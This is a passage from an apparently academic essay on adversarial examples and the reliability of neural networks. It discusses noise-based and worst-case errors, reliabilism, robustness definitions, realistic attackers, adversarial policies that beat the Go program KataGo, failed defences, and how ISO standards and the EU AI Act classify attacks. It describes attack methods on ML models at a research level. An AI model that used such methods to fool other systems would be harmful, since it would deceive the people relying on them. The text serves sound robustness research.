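The accuracy of the calculation depends on how the engineer collected the pictures. Ten thousand frames filmed while driving past one sign are closer to one test than to 10,000 independent tests. If a developer uses the same pictures to choose a network and to estimate its accuracy, the estimate will tend to be too high, a problem that Grote, Genin and Sullivan discuss in *Reliability in Machine Learning*. If twenty networks each fail on exactly 0.03% of pictures and their results are independent, the chance that at least one makes no errors on 10,000 pictures is 64%, and a developer who reports only that network's result will overstate its accuracy.

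New pictures must also come from the same source as the test pictures, and a slight difference can invalidate the estimate. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, added heavy random noise to photographs and found that a network trained on noisy pictures was 57% accurate on them. Its accuracy was 10% on a public collection of photographs that had the same kind of noise but were stored as compressed files. People can hardly see the effect of the compression, and nobody designed it to fool a network.

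### Random changes and chosen changes

An attacker chooses inputs that do not come from the same source as the test inputs. In the earlier artificial task, the classifier that averages 10,000 weak features remains 99.86% accurate when every feature moves up or down by 0.06 at random. Its accuracy is 0.13% when an attacker chooses the directions.

Both figures follow from how shifts add up in an average. The weak features of a typical input with the label +1 average 0.03. Random shifts mostly cancel, so they move this average by only about 0.06/√10,000, or 0.0006. They would have to move it fifty times as far to bring it down to zero, which happens only if at least three quarters of the 10,000 shifts point downwards. The probability of that is less than 1 in 10⁵⁴⁰. The attacker points all the shifts downwards, which moves the average by the full 0.06.

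A tester who draws shifts at random will therefore almost never find the ones that make this input fail, and will correctly conclude that such shifts are a negligible share of the total. But a reliability estimate weights each input by how often it normally occurs, so it doesn't hold when an attacker can supply a rare input every time.

Galloway, Golubeva and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem*, apply the engineering concept of fault tolerance, which lies between the average and the worst case. A fault-tolerant system continues to perform within its specification when one of its parts develops a fault, and its performance should decline gradually as the fault gets worse. They treat an altered input as an external fault. When they exposed networks that read house numbers to noise, rotations, deformations and attacks, the networks tolerated random noise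 best. One network was 94% accurate on clean pictures. Another, trained with a penalty on large weights, was only 90% accurate, but its performance declined more gradually under attack. An engineer who looked only at clean accuracy would choose the first network, which might be the worse choice if attacks are likely.

### How errors in noise imply errors nearby

Ford and colleagues relate the two kinds of failure through the error set E, which contains every input that the network labels wrongly. They assume that noise and small changes do not change the correct label. One can then measure the share of noisy copies of a picture that fall in E, which reflects how much of the space around the picture the errors take up, and the distance from the picture to the nearest point of E.

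For a classifier with a flat boundary, the first answer determines the second. Gaussian noise of size σ adds to each pixel value an independent random number from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A picture with n values then moves a distance of about σ√n. But only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the picture across, and that part has a standard deviation of just σ. If a share μ of the noisy copies cross the boundary, its distance from the original picture is

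d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than t, so Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the boundary is 0.23 from the original picture. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a typical noisy copy is about 39 from the original. The nearest error is more than 160 times closer to the original than the noisy copies on which the tester saw errors.

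The averaging classifier has a flat boundary, so it can serve as a check on the formula. Its typical input is 3 away from the nearest error, because an attacker has to lower each of the 10,000 features by 0.03, and 0.03 · √10,000 is 3. Noise with σ = 1 moves the average by about 0.01, so a noisy copy crosses the boundary only when the average shifts by at least three standard deviations in the wrong direction, which happens to 0.13% of copies. Applying the formula to that rate also gives a distance of 3. A tester can therefore detect the weakness with random noise if the noise is large enough to cause some errors.

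Real networks have curved boundaries. A theorem about the Gaussian distribution, the isoperimetric inequality, still gives a limit that holds for every classifier. If noise causes errors at a rate μ below one half, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. Among all error sets with the same μ, one with a flat boundary keeps the copies farthest away, so curving the boundary cannot improve on it. The limit grows slowly as errors become rarer, as these values for σ = 0.1 show:

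| Share of noisy copies labelled wrongly | At least half of the copies have an error within |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.03% | 0.34 |
| One in a billion | 0.60 |

The theorem shows that errors are near when the error rate in noise is high, but a low rate does not prove that they are far away, because a thin region of errors can pass close to a picture while taking up almost no volume. Suppose a developer wants most noisy copies of a picture to be more than 0.5 away from any error. With σ = 0.1, the error rate in noise must then be below about 1 in 3.5 million. Confirming this would take about ten million noisy copies of that one picture without an error, and even then most copies could still be within 0.5 of an error.

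It also concerns the noisy copies rather than the original picture. Ford and colleagues used projected gradient descent to search for errors near the original pictures, in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Most were about as far away as the flat-boundary formula predicts. When noise with σ = 0.08 was added to a photograph of a panda, the network answered "miniature poodle" for 0.1% of the noisy copies. From that rate, the formula predicts an error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong label found a much closer error, at 0.024, which the rate of poodle answers had not revealed. There the network answered "indri", a kind of lemur.

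These results help explain adversarial examples, many of which are the nearest points in a large region of errors that random noise also sometimes reaches. But resistance to small changes and accuracy in noise do not always improve together. Mądry and colleagues trained a network for handwritten digits against attacks, and it became more resistant to small changes without improving in noise. Errors in noise are also hard to remove. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noisy pictures with σ = 0.15 until it was 99.9% accurate on them, but it was only 77.5% accurate on new pictures with the same noise.

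Testing a network on noisy inputs is still an easy way to expose a bad defence. Several published defences had made gradients useless to an attacker but had not moved the errors farther from the original inputs. Ford and colleagues found that none of these defences made the network more accurate on noisy inputs.

### Reliable processes and the generality problem

Philosophers also use reliability to judge individual beliefs. According to Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. Durán and Formanek (2018) repeat his comparison with an espresso machine in *Grounds for trust*. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, but there is much less reason to expect another good cup from a bad machine that got lucky.

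On this view, a passenger can be justified in believing that there is a stop sign ahead based on the network's output. It is enough that trusting the network mostly leads to true beliefs, even if she knows no statistics. Her belief is justified even when the network is wrong.

But a belief never comes from just one kind of process. PhilPapers' *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* uses the example of someone who believes he is looking at a computer. His belief comes from visual perception, from visual perception under favourable conditions, and from visual perception under favourable conditions at that place and time. These processes can differ in reliability, so reliabilism needs a way to choose which one to assess.

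For a network under attack, the choice can reverse the verdict. Someone who believes the label that Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network gives an attacked picture is relying on all of the following processes at once:

| Believing the network's label for | Share of true beliefs |
|---|---|
| An unaltered test picture | 95.2% |
| A picture from a stream in which an attacker alters 1 in 100 | 94.3% |
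| A picture from a stream in which an attacker alters 1 in 10 | 86.0% |
| A picture from a stream in which an attacker alters half | 49.4% |
| An attacked picture | 3.5% |
| This very picture | 0% or 100% |

The first row applies only if "test picture" includes the altered version of one, and the network's makers would probably describe it that way until they heard of the attack. The middle rows depend on the number of attackers, which is not a property of the network.

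James Beebe suggested using statistics to choose how narrowly to define a process when judging its reliability. Roughly, one keeps dividing the process into narrower kinds until further division no longer changes the share of true beliefs. *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* (2013) presents a proof that this either gives no definite answer or reduces reliability to truth. An ordinary classifier is a clear example of the second outcome, because it always gives the same picture the same label. One can therefore keep dividing until each kind contains a single picture, and calling the process reliable then means only that it labeled that picture correctly.

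Another proposal counts only inputs similar to the actual one. As Grote and colleagues report, Buijsman argues that a process needs to be reliable only over a local range, as long as the range is large enough to rule out an accidental match between input and output. This seems well suited to adversarial examples, which are very similar to the original input. But it doesn't settle whether to judge reliability within the range by the average or the worst case. For the averaging classifier and its typical input, all but a vanishingly small share of random shifts by 0.06 give the right label, so the process is almost perfectly reliable on average. If one bad input in the range is enough to make a process unreliable, the classifier is not reliable there at all.

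People often follow Hans Reichenbach's rule of using the narrowest reference class for which they have good statistics. A user who knows only that an attacker alters one picture in a hundred should give a label a 94.3% chance of being right. If she learns that this picture is one of the altered ones, she should lower that to 3.5%. She can use the rule to decide how far to trust a single output, but the answer depends on what she knows, and Goldman's theory was meant to do without such knowledge.

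Some philosophers doubt that any success rate, however high, is enough for knowledge. Someone who holds one of ten million lottery tickets can be nearly certain that it will lose, but many would deny that she knows this before the draw. Grote and colleagues describe Vandenburgh's argument that predictive accuracy is likewise not enough, and that a model must also register the right features and predict correctly in counterfactual situations. He compares this requirement with the safety condition in epistemology, which requires that a belief could not easily have been false.

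Goldman's example of fake barns shows what this condition adds. A man drives through a district full of barn façades and happens to look at the only real barn. His belief that he sees a barn is true, but he could easily have been wrong. A passenger in a self-driving car is in the same position if someone has put misleading stickers on every stop sign in town except the one the car photographs. The network correctly reports a stop sign, but by this standard the passenger still does not know that there is one ahead.

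How easily a belief could have been false depends on whether someone could easily have made a harmful change to the picture, not on how small that change is. A harmful change may alter the picture by only eight brightness levels, but if nobody within a thousand kilometres has the means or the wish to make it, it could not easily have happened. The same output from the same network can therefore be knowledge on a road where nobody would make the change, but only luck on a road where someone easily could have.

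### Whether an attack removes an ability or blocks it

Ernest Sosa analyzes competence rather than rates of success. He says a complete competence consists of a seat, a shape and a situation. A good driver asleep in bed still has the seat, her underlying skill, but she is not in the right shape, because she is not awake, or in the right situation, because she is not on a road.

The seat of a network's competence would be its trained weights. Its shape would be the state of the computer that runs them, for example whether the memory is free of faults. Its situation would include the light, the camera and everything else that affects the picture before it reaches the network. An attack on the picture changes neither the weights nor the computer, so it can only spoil the situation. The network therefore seems to keep its skill, just as a driver who hits a patch of ice still knows how to drive.

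Almost every driver loses control on ice, so the failure can be explained without examining the driver. But if a man who otherwise drove well left the road whenever the sky was imperceptibly bluer, few people would call him a skilled driver in an unlucky situation. They would say he had only ever been able to drive under certain skies. Whether an altered picture is more like the ice or the sky depends on the conditions in which the network has to work. Sosa's three-part account of competence attributes the failure to the situation, but that alone does not excuse the network.

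Sosa also has a test for single successes. A shot is apt if it hits the target because of the archer's skill. Suppose a gust of wind blows a well-aimed arrow off course and a second gust blows it back. The arrow hits, but the shot is not apt. Similarly, a picture of a stop sign might be too dark for a network to recognise, but a prankster might have added a pattern that makes the network answer "stop sign" to any picture. The label is then correct and would raise the network's test score, but it doesn't result from the network's ability to recognise signs.

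A glass wrapped in packing material is still fragile, even though it doesn't break when someone drops it. Philosophers who study dispositions say that the packing masks the glass's fragility. Perhaps an attack masks the network's ability in the same way, since the network labels the picture correctly again once the alteration is removed.

That shows only that the network can label unaltered pictures, which nobody disputed. The attack tested a different ability, that of labeling pictures correctly despite any change of up to eight brightness levels. An ordinarily trained network never had this second ability, and the attack did not remove or mask the first.

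A defender could answer that a disposition does not have to show itself every time. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman have proposed that something has a disposition if it would respond in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. By that measure, the averaging classifier is strongly disposed to keep its label when its inputs change a little, because almost no pattern of small changes affects it. This is a fair description of how it behaves in noise, but a poor one of its ability to withstand opponents. Similarly, a chess player who almost always beats people who move at random has not shown that she can beat someone who is trying to win.

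Masking fits best when a network relies on the right cue and an attack interferes through something unrelated to it. Nakkiran's adversarial bugs may be examples, since his attacks avoided the useful features that networks share. When an attack instead reverses a fragile feature that had produced the right answers, it masks nothing, because the network's competence depended on that feature. Deciding how much credit a single correct label deserves requires knowing which cue produced it, and a success rate does not include that information.

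### Trusting a computation that nobody can follow

Durán and Formanek ask how scientists can be justified in believing the results of a computer simulation. A simulation may take too many steps for anyone to check them all. They call such a process epistemically opaque, but argue that people can still be justified in relying on it. Under their computational reliabilism, which adapts Goldman's theory, a researcher is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable simulation. Unlike Goldman, they also expect her to give reasons for thinking that the methods that support the simulation's reliability are themselves reliable.

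They name four sources of such support. The first is verification and validation, which for a simulation means checking the program against its mathematical model and the results against the world. The second is robustness analysis, which looks for results that several different models share. The third is a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and the fourth is expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own. Durán (2023) extends the theory to machine learning, where people are justified in believing an output once they have identified suitable indicators of reliability.

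Robustness analysis in this sense checks whether different models agree on a result, which has little to do with adversarial robustness. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy, one that represents individual people and one that divides the population into connected groups. When models this different agree, the result is unlikely to be an accident of one model's design.

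Agreement between neural networks is much weaker evidence that their answer is correct, because an attack on one often fools others trained on similar data. Agreement between networks trained by different methods should be stronger evidence, since attacks transfer less well between them. But an attacker who knows all the networks can still search for a picture that fools every one of them.

Under computational reliabilism, the record of the whole method justifies trust in a single output. That record is just as good when an attacker has altered the picture, so a user with no hint of an attack is justified in believing the wrong label. Durán and Formanek accept that justified results can be false. But the record also includes failures, such as published attacks on networks of the same kind. A user who has read about these attacks and has reason to expect an attacker can no longer rely on thousands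 of successes with unaltered pictures.

Grote and colleagues doubt that the theory can support judgements about reliability in machine learning. Formal guarantees are hard to get for deep networks. A history of use and the trust of experts are evidence of reliability only where a field already has sound standards for using such models, and people in medicine and criminal justice are still debating what those standards should be. The theory may therefore presuppose the judgements it is supposed to support.

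### Robust to which changes?

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue that calling a network robust is incomplete until one says what has to stay stable and under which changes. They call the thing that should stay stable the target and the thing that changes the modifier. One also has to state the domain, which is the set of changes to the modifier that matter, and a tolerance for how much the target may vary. With a target T, a modifier M, a domain D and a tolerance α, T is robust if

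d(T, T after setting M to m) ≤ α for every m in D

where d measures the difference between the two values of the target. Let the target be the averaging classifier's accuracy, the modifier the way its inputs arise, and the tolerance one percentage point. If the domain contains only random shifts of 0.06, accuracy falls by 0.01 points and the classifier is robust. If the domain also contains shifts that an attacker has chosen, accuracy falls by 99.74 points and it is not. People who call the same classifier robust and fragile may simply have different domains in mind.

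The words "for every m" make this a worst-case standard. Freiesleben and Grote contrast it with uncertainty quantification, which weights possible circumstances by how likely they are. A single improbable circumstance can destroy robustness while hardly affecting the estimated uncertainty. How strict the standard is depends on which circumstances its domain includes, and they see no point in including all of them, because any model does badly in some.

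A network can also gain robustness in one domain and lose it in another. Ford and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network that had been trained to resist attacks. On pictures with severely altered contrast, its accuracy was 55.3%, whereas an ordinarily trained network reached 85.7%. If the engineer's cars drive in fog and nobody is attacking them, the ordinarily trained network could be safer, even though it is more vulnerable to attack. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and Trustworthiness in AI*, studies the limits of any precise notion of robustness. He takes trustworthiness to imply robustness, so those limits also matter for trust.

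Freiesleben and Grote find uncertainty quantification more useful than robustness for judging a single prediction. A doctor could follow a model's prediction when its reported uncertainty is low and give it little weight when the uncertainty is high. This is sensible for ordinary inputs, but under attack the network's confidence is a bad guide because the attacker's changes affect it too, as they did in Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier.

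### What a good record says about one output

Grote and colleagues point out that statistical guarantees are limited even without an attacker. A guarantee applies to the procedure of drawing a test set and measuring accuracy on it, and it holds before anyone draws the pictures. The set actually drawn may happen to be unrepresentative. The engineer's 95% confidence means that she used a method that rarely misleads. Similarly, the network's accuracy means that its labels are rarely wrong, but neither figure shows which cases went wrong.

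To say more about a particular output, one needs evidence about that output. Some of it may come from outside the network. Grote and colleagues note that decision-makers rarely have only a model's prediction to go on, and a car might also have a map that marks a stop sign at the junction. Evidence can also come from inside the network. They mention a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Someone who knew this would distrust its answer for a wolf on grass, however accurate it was overall. Grote and colleagues warn, though, that the tools for explaining such models can be wrong.

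Verification can provide stricter evidence. Let x be the picture the camera took, and x′ the picture the network receives after an attacker changes x by at most ε. If a verifier proves that the network is locally robust at x′ with budget ε, the network would have given x the same label, so the label is wrong only if the network would also have mislabeled x. If the network's clean accuracy is 95.2%, at most about 4.8% of all pictures from the same source can pass this check and still be mislabeled, whichever changes the attacker chooses.

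However, an ordinarily trained network would rarely pass verification, because it is locally robust at so few pictures. A car that acted only on verified labels would have to ignore nearly everything its camera recorded, including stop signs that its network labels correctly.

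## Whether an attack falls within the conditions of use

The carmaker could defend its stop-sign network more simply by saying that it built the network for roads where nobody tampers with signs or pictures, so a failure under attack doesn't count. Every device has some conditions in which its makers never meant it to work, but the carmaker still has to show that these conditions include hostile input.

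### The missile and the telephone

Floridi and colleagues illustrate this kind of defence with an anti-aircraft missile. A missile that misses its target may still be functioning properly, because it may have been capable of hitting it. If it cannot hit the target, it is not functioning properly, provided that it was built for that kind of target and could reasonably be expected to hit it. If it was built for slow aircraft, its inability to hit a modern jet fighter has no bearing on whether it functions properly. Their other example is a telephone used as a doorstop. If the door swings shut anyway, the telephone is not a faulty doorstop, because being used as a doorstop does not make it one.

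An attacked network is more like the missile than the telephone. The car still uses the network for its intended purpose, recognising stop signs, and only the circumstances have changed.

The comparison helps the carmaker less than it might seem to, because the jet is outside the missile's conditions of use due to its speed, not because its pilot is hostile. The pilot of a slow bomber might also swerve or release flares to mislead the missile. If the missile missed, its maker could hardly excuse the miss by saying it had designed the missile for pilots who fly straight, since anyone who fires at an aircraft has to expect the pilot to try to escape.

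The missile's crew can also recognise a jet and hold their fire. A driver cannot see a change of eight brightness levels, so she could not follow an instruction to ignore the network when someone has altered the picture.

### Sorting notes and reading cheques

Suppose a company trains a network to read handwritten numbers and sells it to two customers. One makes an app that sorts people's private notes by the dates written on them. The other is a bank, whose cash machines use the network to read the amounts on cheques. Both copies have the same weights, and both read the same altered picture of a 1 as a 7.

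People who use the note-sorting app want it to read their own notes correctly. The conditions of use include bad handwriting, dim light and coffee stains, because these occur in ordinary use. They don't include attacks, because someone with access to the notes could delete them more easily than alter them, and would gain almost nothing by sending one to the wrong folder. A researcher who fools the network with altered pictures has therefore found no fault in it as a note sorter.

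At the bank, the person who supplies the cheque may profit if the network reads 100 as 700. People forged cheques long before machines read them, so the bank has to expect some dishonest customers, even if they are rare. Hostile input is therefore within the network's conditions of use.

An attack on a network that reads cheques may not take the form of an adversarial example. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, consider a cheque that a person reads as one amount and a network reads as a larger one. They doubt that it would appeal to a criminal, because a bank teller who looked at the picture would see that it did not match the transaction, and the bank would reverse the payment sooner. An ordinary forgery could be more attractive because it misleads the teller as well. The network would then do its job by reading the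 forged amount correctly, but the bank would still lose the money.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, argues in a passage under his own name that researchers should test networks in conditions close to those in which people will use them. He thinks it is usually too optimistic to assume that no attacker is ever present, and too pessimistic to assume that one always is. If attackers supply a share q of the inputs, the accuracy to expect is

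(1 − q) · clean accuracy + q · robust accuracy

Suppose that the company offers two readers with the same accuracies as two of the CIFAR-10 networks that Ilyas and colleagues trained. The ordinary one is right on 95.25% of unaltered pictures and 4.49% of attacked ones. The one trained against attacks is right on 90.83% and 82.48%. The ordinary reader is 4.42 points better without an attack and 77.99 points worse under one, so the two are equally accurate overall when

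4.42 · (1 − q) = 77.99 · q

which gives a q of about 5.4%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison from earlier work, in which one defended network was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

This calculation gives every error the same weight. If an error caused by an attacker costs the bank 100 times as much as any other error, the ordinary reader loses its advantage once attackers supply about 0.06% of the cheques. The bank could then reasonably reject a network that is the better choice for the app.

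### What a realistic attacker would do

Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers on defences assume the same kind of attacker, who receives a randomly drawn input and may change it only within a small budget. They looked for real attackers who work under this restriction, and classified attackers by what they have to preserve:

| Constraint on the attacker | Example from Gilmer and colleagues |
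|---|---|
| Nobody may be able to tell the altered input from the original | No convincing example found |
| The content has to survive | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match illegally without a copyright filter recognising it |
| The input must not look suspicious | Walking past guards and a face-recognition camera in disguise |
| The input has to carry some payload | Sending spam, or malware that still runs |
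| None | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

People watching a pirated boxing match will put up with odd cropping or a visible border, so the pirate has no reason to keep changes to the video small. Spammers create their own images from scratch.

The stop sign is the most common example in papers about defences. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign could cover it with a bag or knock it down. Both methods work in any light and from any angle, and require no knowledge of machine learning. A self-driving car already has to cope with signs that have blown over and with pedestrians whose shirts have road signs printed on them. Gilmer and colleagues therefore doubt that making a network better at resisting invisible changes is an improvement if it becomes worse at recognising ordinary signs.

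An attacker can also leave the input unaltered and wait for the network to make a mistake, which is called the test set attack. With randomly drawn pictures, this would take about 21 attempts on average against the ordinary CIFAR-10 network above, but only about 11 against the one trained to resist attack. Training a network to resist small changes can therefore make it easier to defeat with unaltered pictures.

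Resistance to small changes doesn't carry over to large ones either. Gilmer and colleagues tested a digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and which nobody had broken within that limit. When they changed only the background, leaving the digit easy to read, accuracy fell to 0%. In a simpler attack, they drew a straight line across the picture at a random angle. This took a median of six attempts to cause an error and didn't require access to the network's weights.

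These arguments count against using invisible changes as a model of crime, but not against planning for attackers. Vandals damage road signs, so deliberate interference is within the conditions of use of any system that reads them. But robust accuracy at 8/255 is a poor measure of how well the network would read vandalized signs.

Goodfellow takes small changes more seriously. He argues that security depends on how easily an attacker can find an error, repeat it and transfer it to other networks, even if errors occur on only a small share of all possible inputs. The fast gradient sign method produces only one altered version of each picture, but that version usually fools an undefended network.

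Gilmer and colleagues also acknowledged that a realistic case might turn up later. Chatbots that accept images may be one. A stranger who alters a picture has a reason to keep the alteration invisible, because a user who noticed it might not upload the picture.

### Go, where every input comes from an opponent

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones, and the player who controls more of the board wins. Every position a Go program has to judge is therefore partly the work of an opponent trying to beat it, so its makers cannot say that hostile input is outside its conditions of use.

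*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. KataGo plays better when its search takes more steps, which Go programmers call visits, before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits it is already much stronger than the best human players.

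KataGo learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues instead trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play a fixed copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attackers could run this network on any position but had no access to its weights or gradients. An untrained program would have lost almost every game to the full KataGo, so the adversary started against an early, weak version and moved to stronger ones as it improved.

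The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The adversary left a few stones in an area that KataGo had surrounded, and KataGo passed without capturing them. Under the computer rules its developers had configured it to use, KataGo did not get points for the area while those stones remained. Human players would normally agree to remove such hopeless stones before counting, and KataGo would have won. Whether it failed therefore depends on which rules are part of its conditions of use. Wang and colleagues easily fixed the weakness by stopping KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games.

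They then trained a new adversary against the repaired program, and it found a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a smaller enemy group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo usually puts its chance of winning above 99%, and its estimate often drops only one move before the capture. With 4,096 visits per move, the original KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. With ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on good home hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Training this adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

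Human amateurs beat the adversary. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from records of the adversary's games and won more than 90% of the time against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The attack worked even when the program started with nine extra stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

Unlike adversarial pictures, these attacks use unusual positions and have no perturbation budget. KataGo and its opponent both receive the full, unaltered position, and KataGo placed many of the stones itself. People can see the whole position too and still judge it better than KataGo does, so Firestone's objection that people pass adversarial tests partly because they cannot see the alteration does not apply here.

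Many players use KataGo to analyse games between people. If such rings hardly ever occur in normal games, the weakness matters about as little for this use as an attack on the note sorter. But when KataGo plays as an opponent, any legal move is within its conditions of use.

A Go program doesn't have to win every game. As Wang and colleagues note, perfect play is far beyond any computer, so every program must have weak spots. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, suggest more attainable standards. Opponents should not be able to make the program lose through blunders a human would avoid, and training an adversary that can beat it should take a lot of computing power. More speculatively, they suggest that the program should be able to overcome its weaknesses efficiently with extra search. KataGo fell short of the first standard in particular, since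 amateurs can easily learn to defend against the ring.

### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using positions where the ring attack was already under way to start 0.08% of the program's training games. The original adversary soon stopped winning when KataGo used even a little search. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the new version, and the retrained adversary used a slightly different ring to win 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

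Tseng and colleagues tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was this same training on hand-picked positions, which had continued and expanded until 2024. The second alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary until it learned to beat it, and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The third was a new program that used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's own network is convolutional, so it combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. KataGo's developer suspected that the network had therefore learned a local method of judging whether a group is safe, and that this method failed on large rings.

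They trained a fresh adversary against each defended program. All three programs used 65,536 visits, a very large amount of search:

| Defence | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-picked positions (May 2024 version) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three of these adversaries used some form of the ring attack, so the network type cannot be the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play training a likely cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore the positions this attack creates.

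With a little search, the program from the nine rounds consistently beat every earlier adversary. Yet the last adversary needed only 26% as much computing power as the program it attacked. People could barely tell the successive rings apart and found them about equally easy to defend against. But what KataGo learned about one ring did not carry over smoothly to the next.

Training against the ring also did not protect KataGo against other attacks. One adversary beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits by getting it to give away two stones needlessly. KataGo planned to recapture, but a rule against repeating earlier positions prohibited that move.

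The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, reports that one adversary's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% at 4,096 visits to 27% at 65,536. Another adversary, playing the program from the nine rounds, won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a later network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers and did better on known examples of the ring. On 24 games that Wang and colleagues supplied, the attack's probability of success fell from 70.44% with a purely convolutional network to 23.91% with the mixed one. The improvement is large, but the games came from an adversary trained against KataGo rather than the mixed network, and Tseng and colleagues' defences also looked good until somebody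 trained a new adversary against them.

Defences for image classifiers have a similar history. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, describes a cycle in which each defence counters a particular attack and new attacks then defeat it. An attacker needs to find only one route that the defence does not cover. Withstanding every attack published so far is therefore a much weaker requirement than withstanding opponents who can devise new ones.

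### How standards and laws classify the failure

Official texts tend to classify failures by their cause. Three international standards do this for road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as a memory fault that corrupts the stop-sign network's weights. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the intended function is inadequate for the circumstances, such as when a network misses signs in fog. This standard excludes cybersecurity threats, which ISO/SAE 21434 covers. Under that standard, manufacturers work out how someone might attack a vehicle, how feasible each attack is and how much harm it could do.

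The same wrong output can come under different standards depending on its cause. If a child puts a sticker on a stop sign and the network reports a speed limit, nothing in the car has broken, so this is an insufficiency of the kind that ISO 21448 covers. If an attacker uses gradients to design an identical sticker and puts it in the same place, the camera takes the same picture and the network makes the same mistake, but a different standard applies because the cause is an attack. This division helps a carmaker assign work to its engineers, but it does not show that the network performed its function in one case and failed in the other.

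It could also leave some attacks uncovered. The attacker with the sticker never touches the car, so a security team focused mainly on protecting the car's electronics might leave stickers to the safety team, whose own standard excludes attacks.

The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists "valid and reliable" and "secure and resilient" as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. It names adversarial examples as a common security concern, but it discusses robustness, defined as maintaining performance in a variety of circumstances, under "valid and reliable". An organisation using the framework could therefore reasonably record a failure under attack under either characteristic.

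Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, also treats faults and attacks separately. Its paragraph on robustness covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, while adversarial examples appear in the paragraph on cybersecurity, described as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Providers of high-risk systems must take measures against such inputs "where appropriate", so they cannot treat attacks as outside their responsibility, but a successful attack does not by itself prove that a provider has broken the law.

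These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants, and the later one to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

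Even then, Article 15 will not apply directly to the braking system, because the Act leaves cars to the EU's vehicle approval rules. Lawmakers must still take the Act's requirements into account when they add to those rules. Reading the amounts on cheques is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses either.

### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The AI Act also bears on who decides a system's conditions of use, because it defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions. The provider's instructions, advertising and technical documentation all count as evidence of this purpose. So if the handwriting company's brochure recommends its reader to banks, a line in the manual restricting it to private notes would not by itself determine its intended purpose.

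"Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of such misuse as well as those of intended use. If the company sold its reader only for notes and a bank used it for cheques, that would be misuse the company might well have foreseen.

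When a forger deposits an altered cheque at a bank that bought the reader to process cheques, the hostile input arrives while the bank is using the reader exactly as the company intended. Calling the attack "misuse" would wrongly suggest that somebody had used the reader outside its intended purpose.

If a maker could set any conditions of use it liked, it could excuse any failure, for example by restricting a network to pictures that the network labels correctly. A condition is useful only if people can check it without already knowing the right answer. They can check "not for use in fog", but they cannot check "only for pictures that nobody has altered" if the alteration is invisible and they have only the picture to go by.

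People can sometimes also meet that second condition by controlling who has access to the pictures, as a team that sorts photographs from its own cameras can. A carmaker can protect the connection between the camera and the network, and an attacker who broke into that connection to change pixels by eight brightness levels might also be able to interfere with the brakes directly. The carmaker therefore has a fairly good case that such changes are outside the network's conditions of use, as long as it secures the car's electronics. It can't make that case for stickers, because anyone can walk up to a stop sign and put one on.

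## Malfunction, design fault or neither

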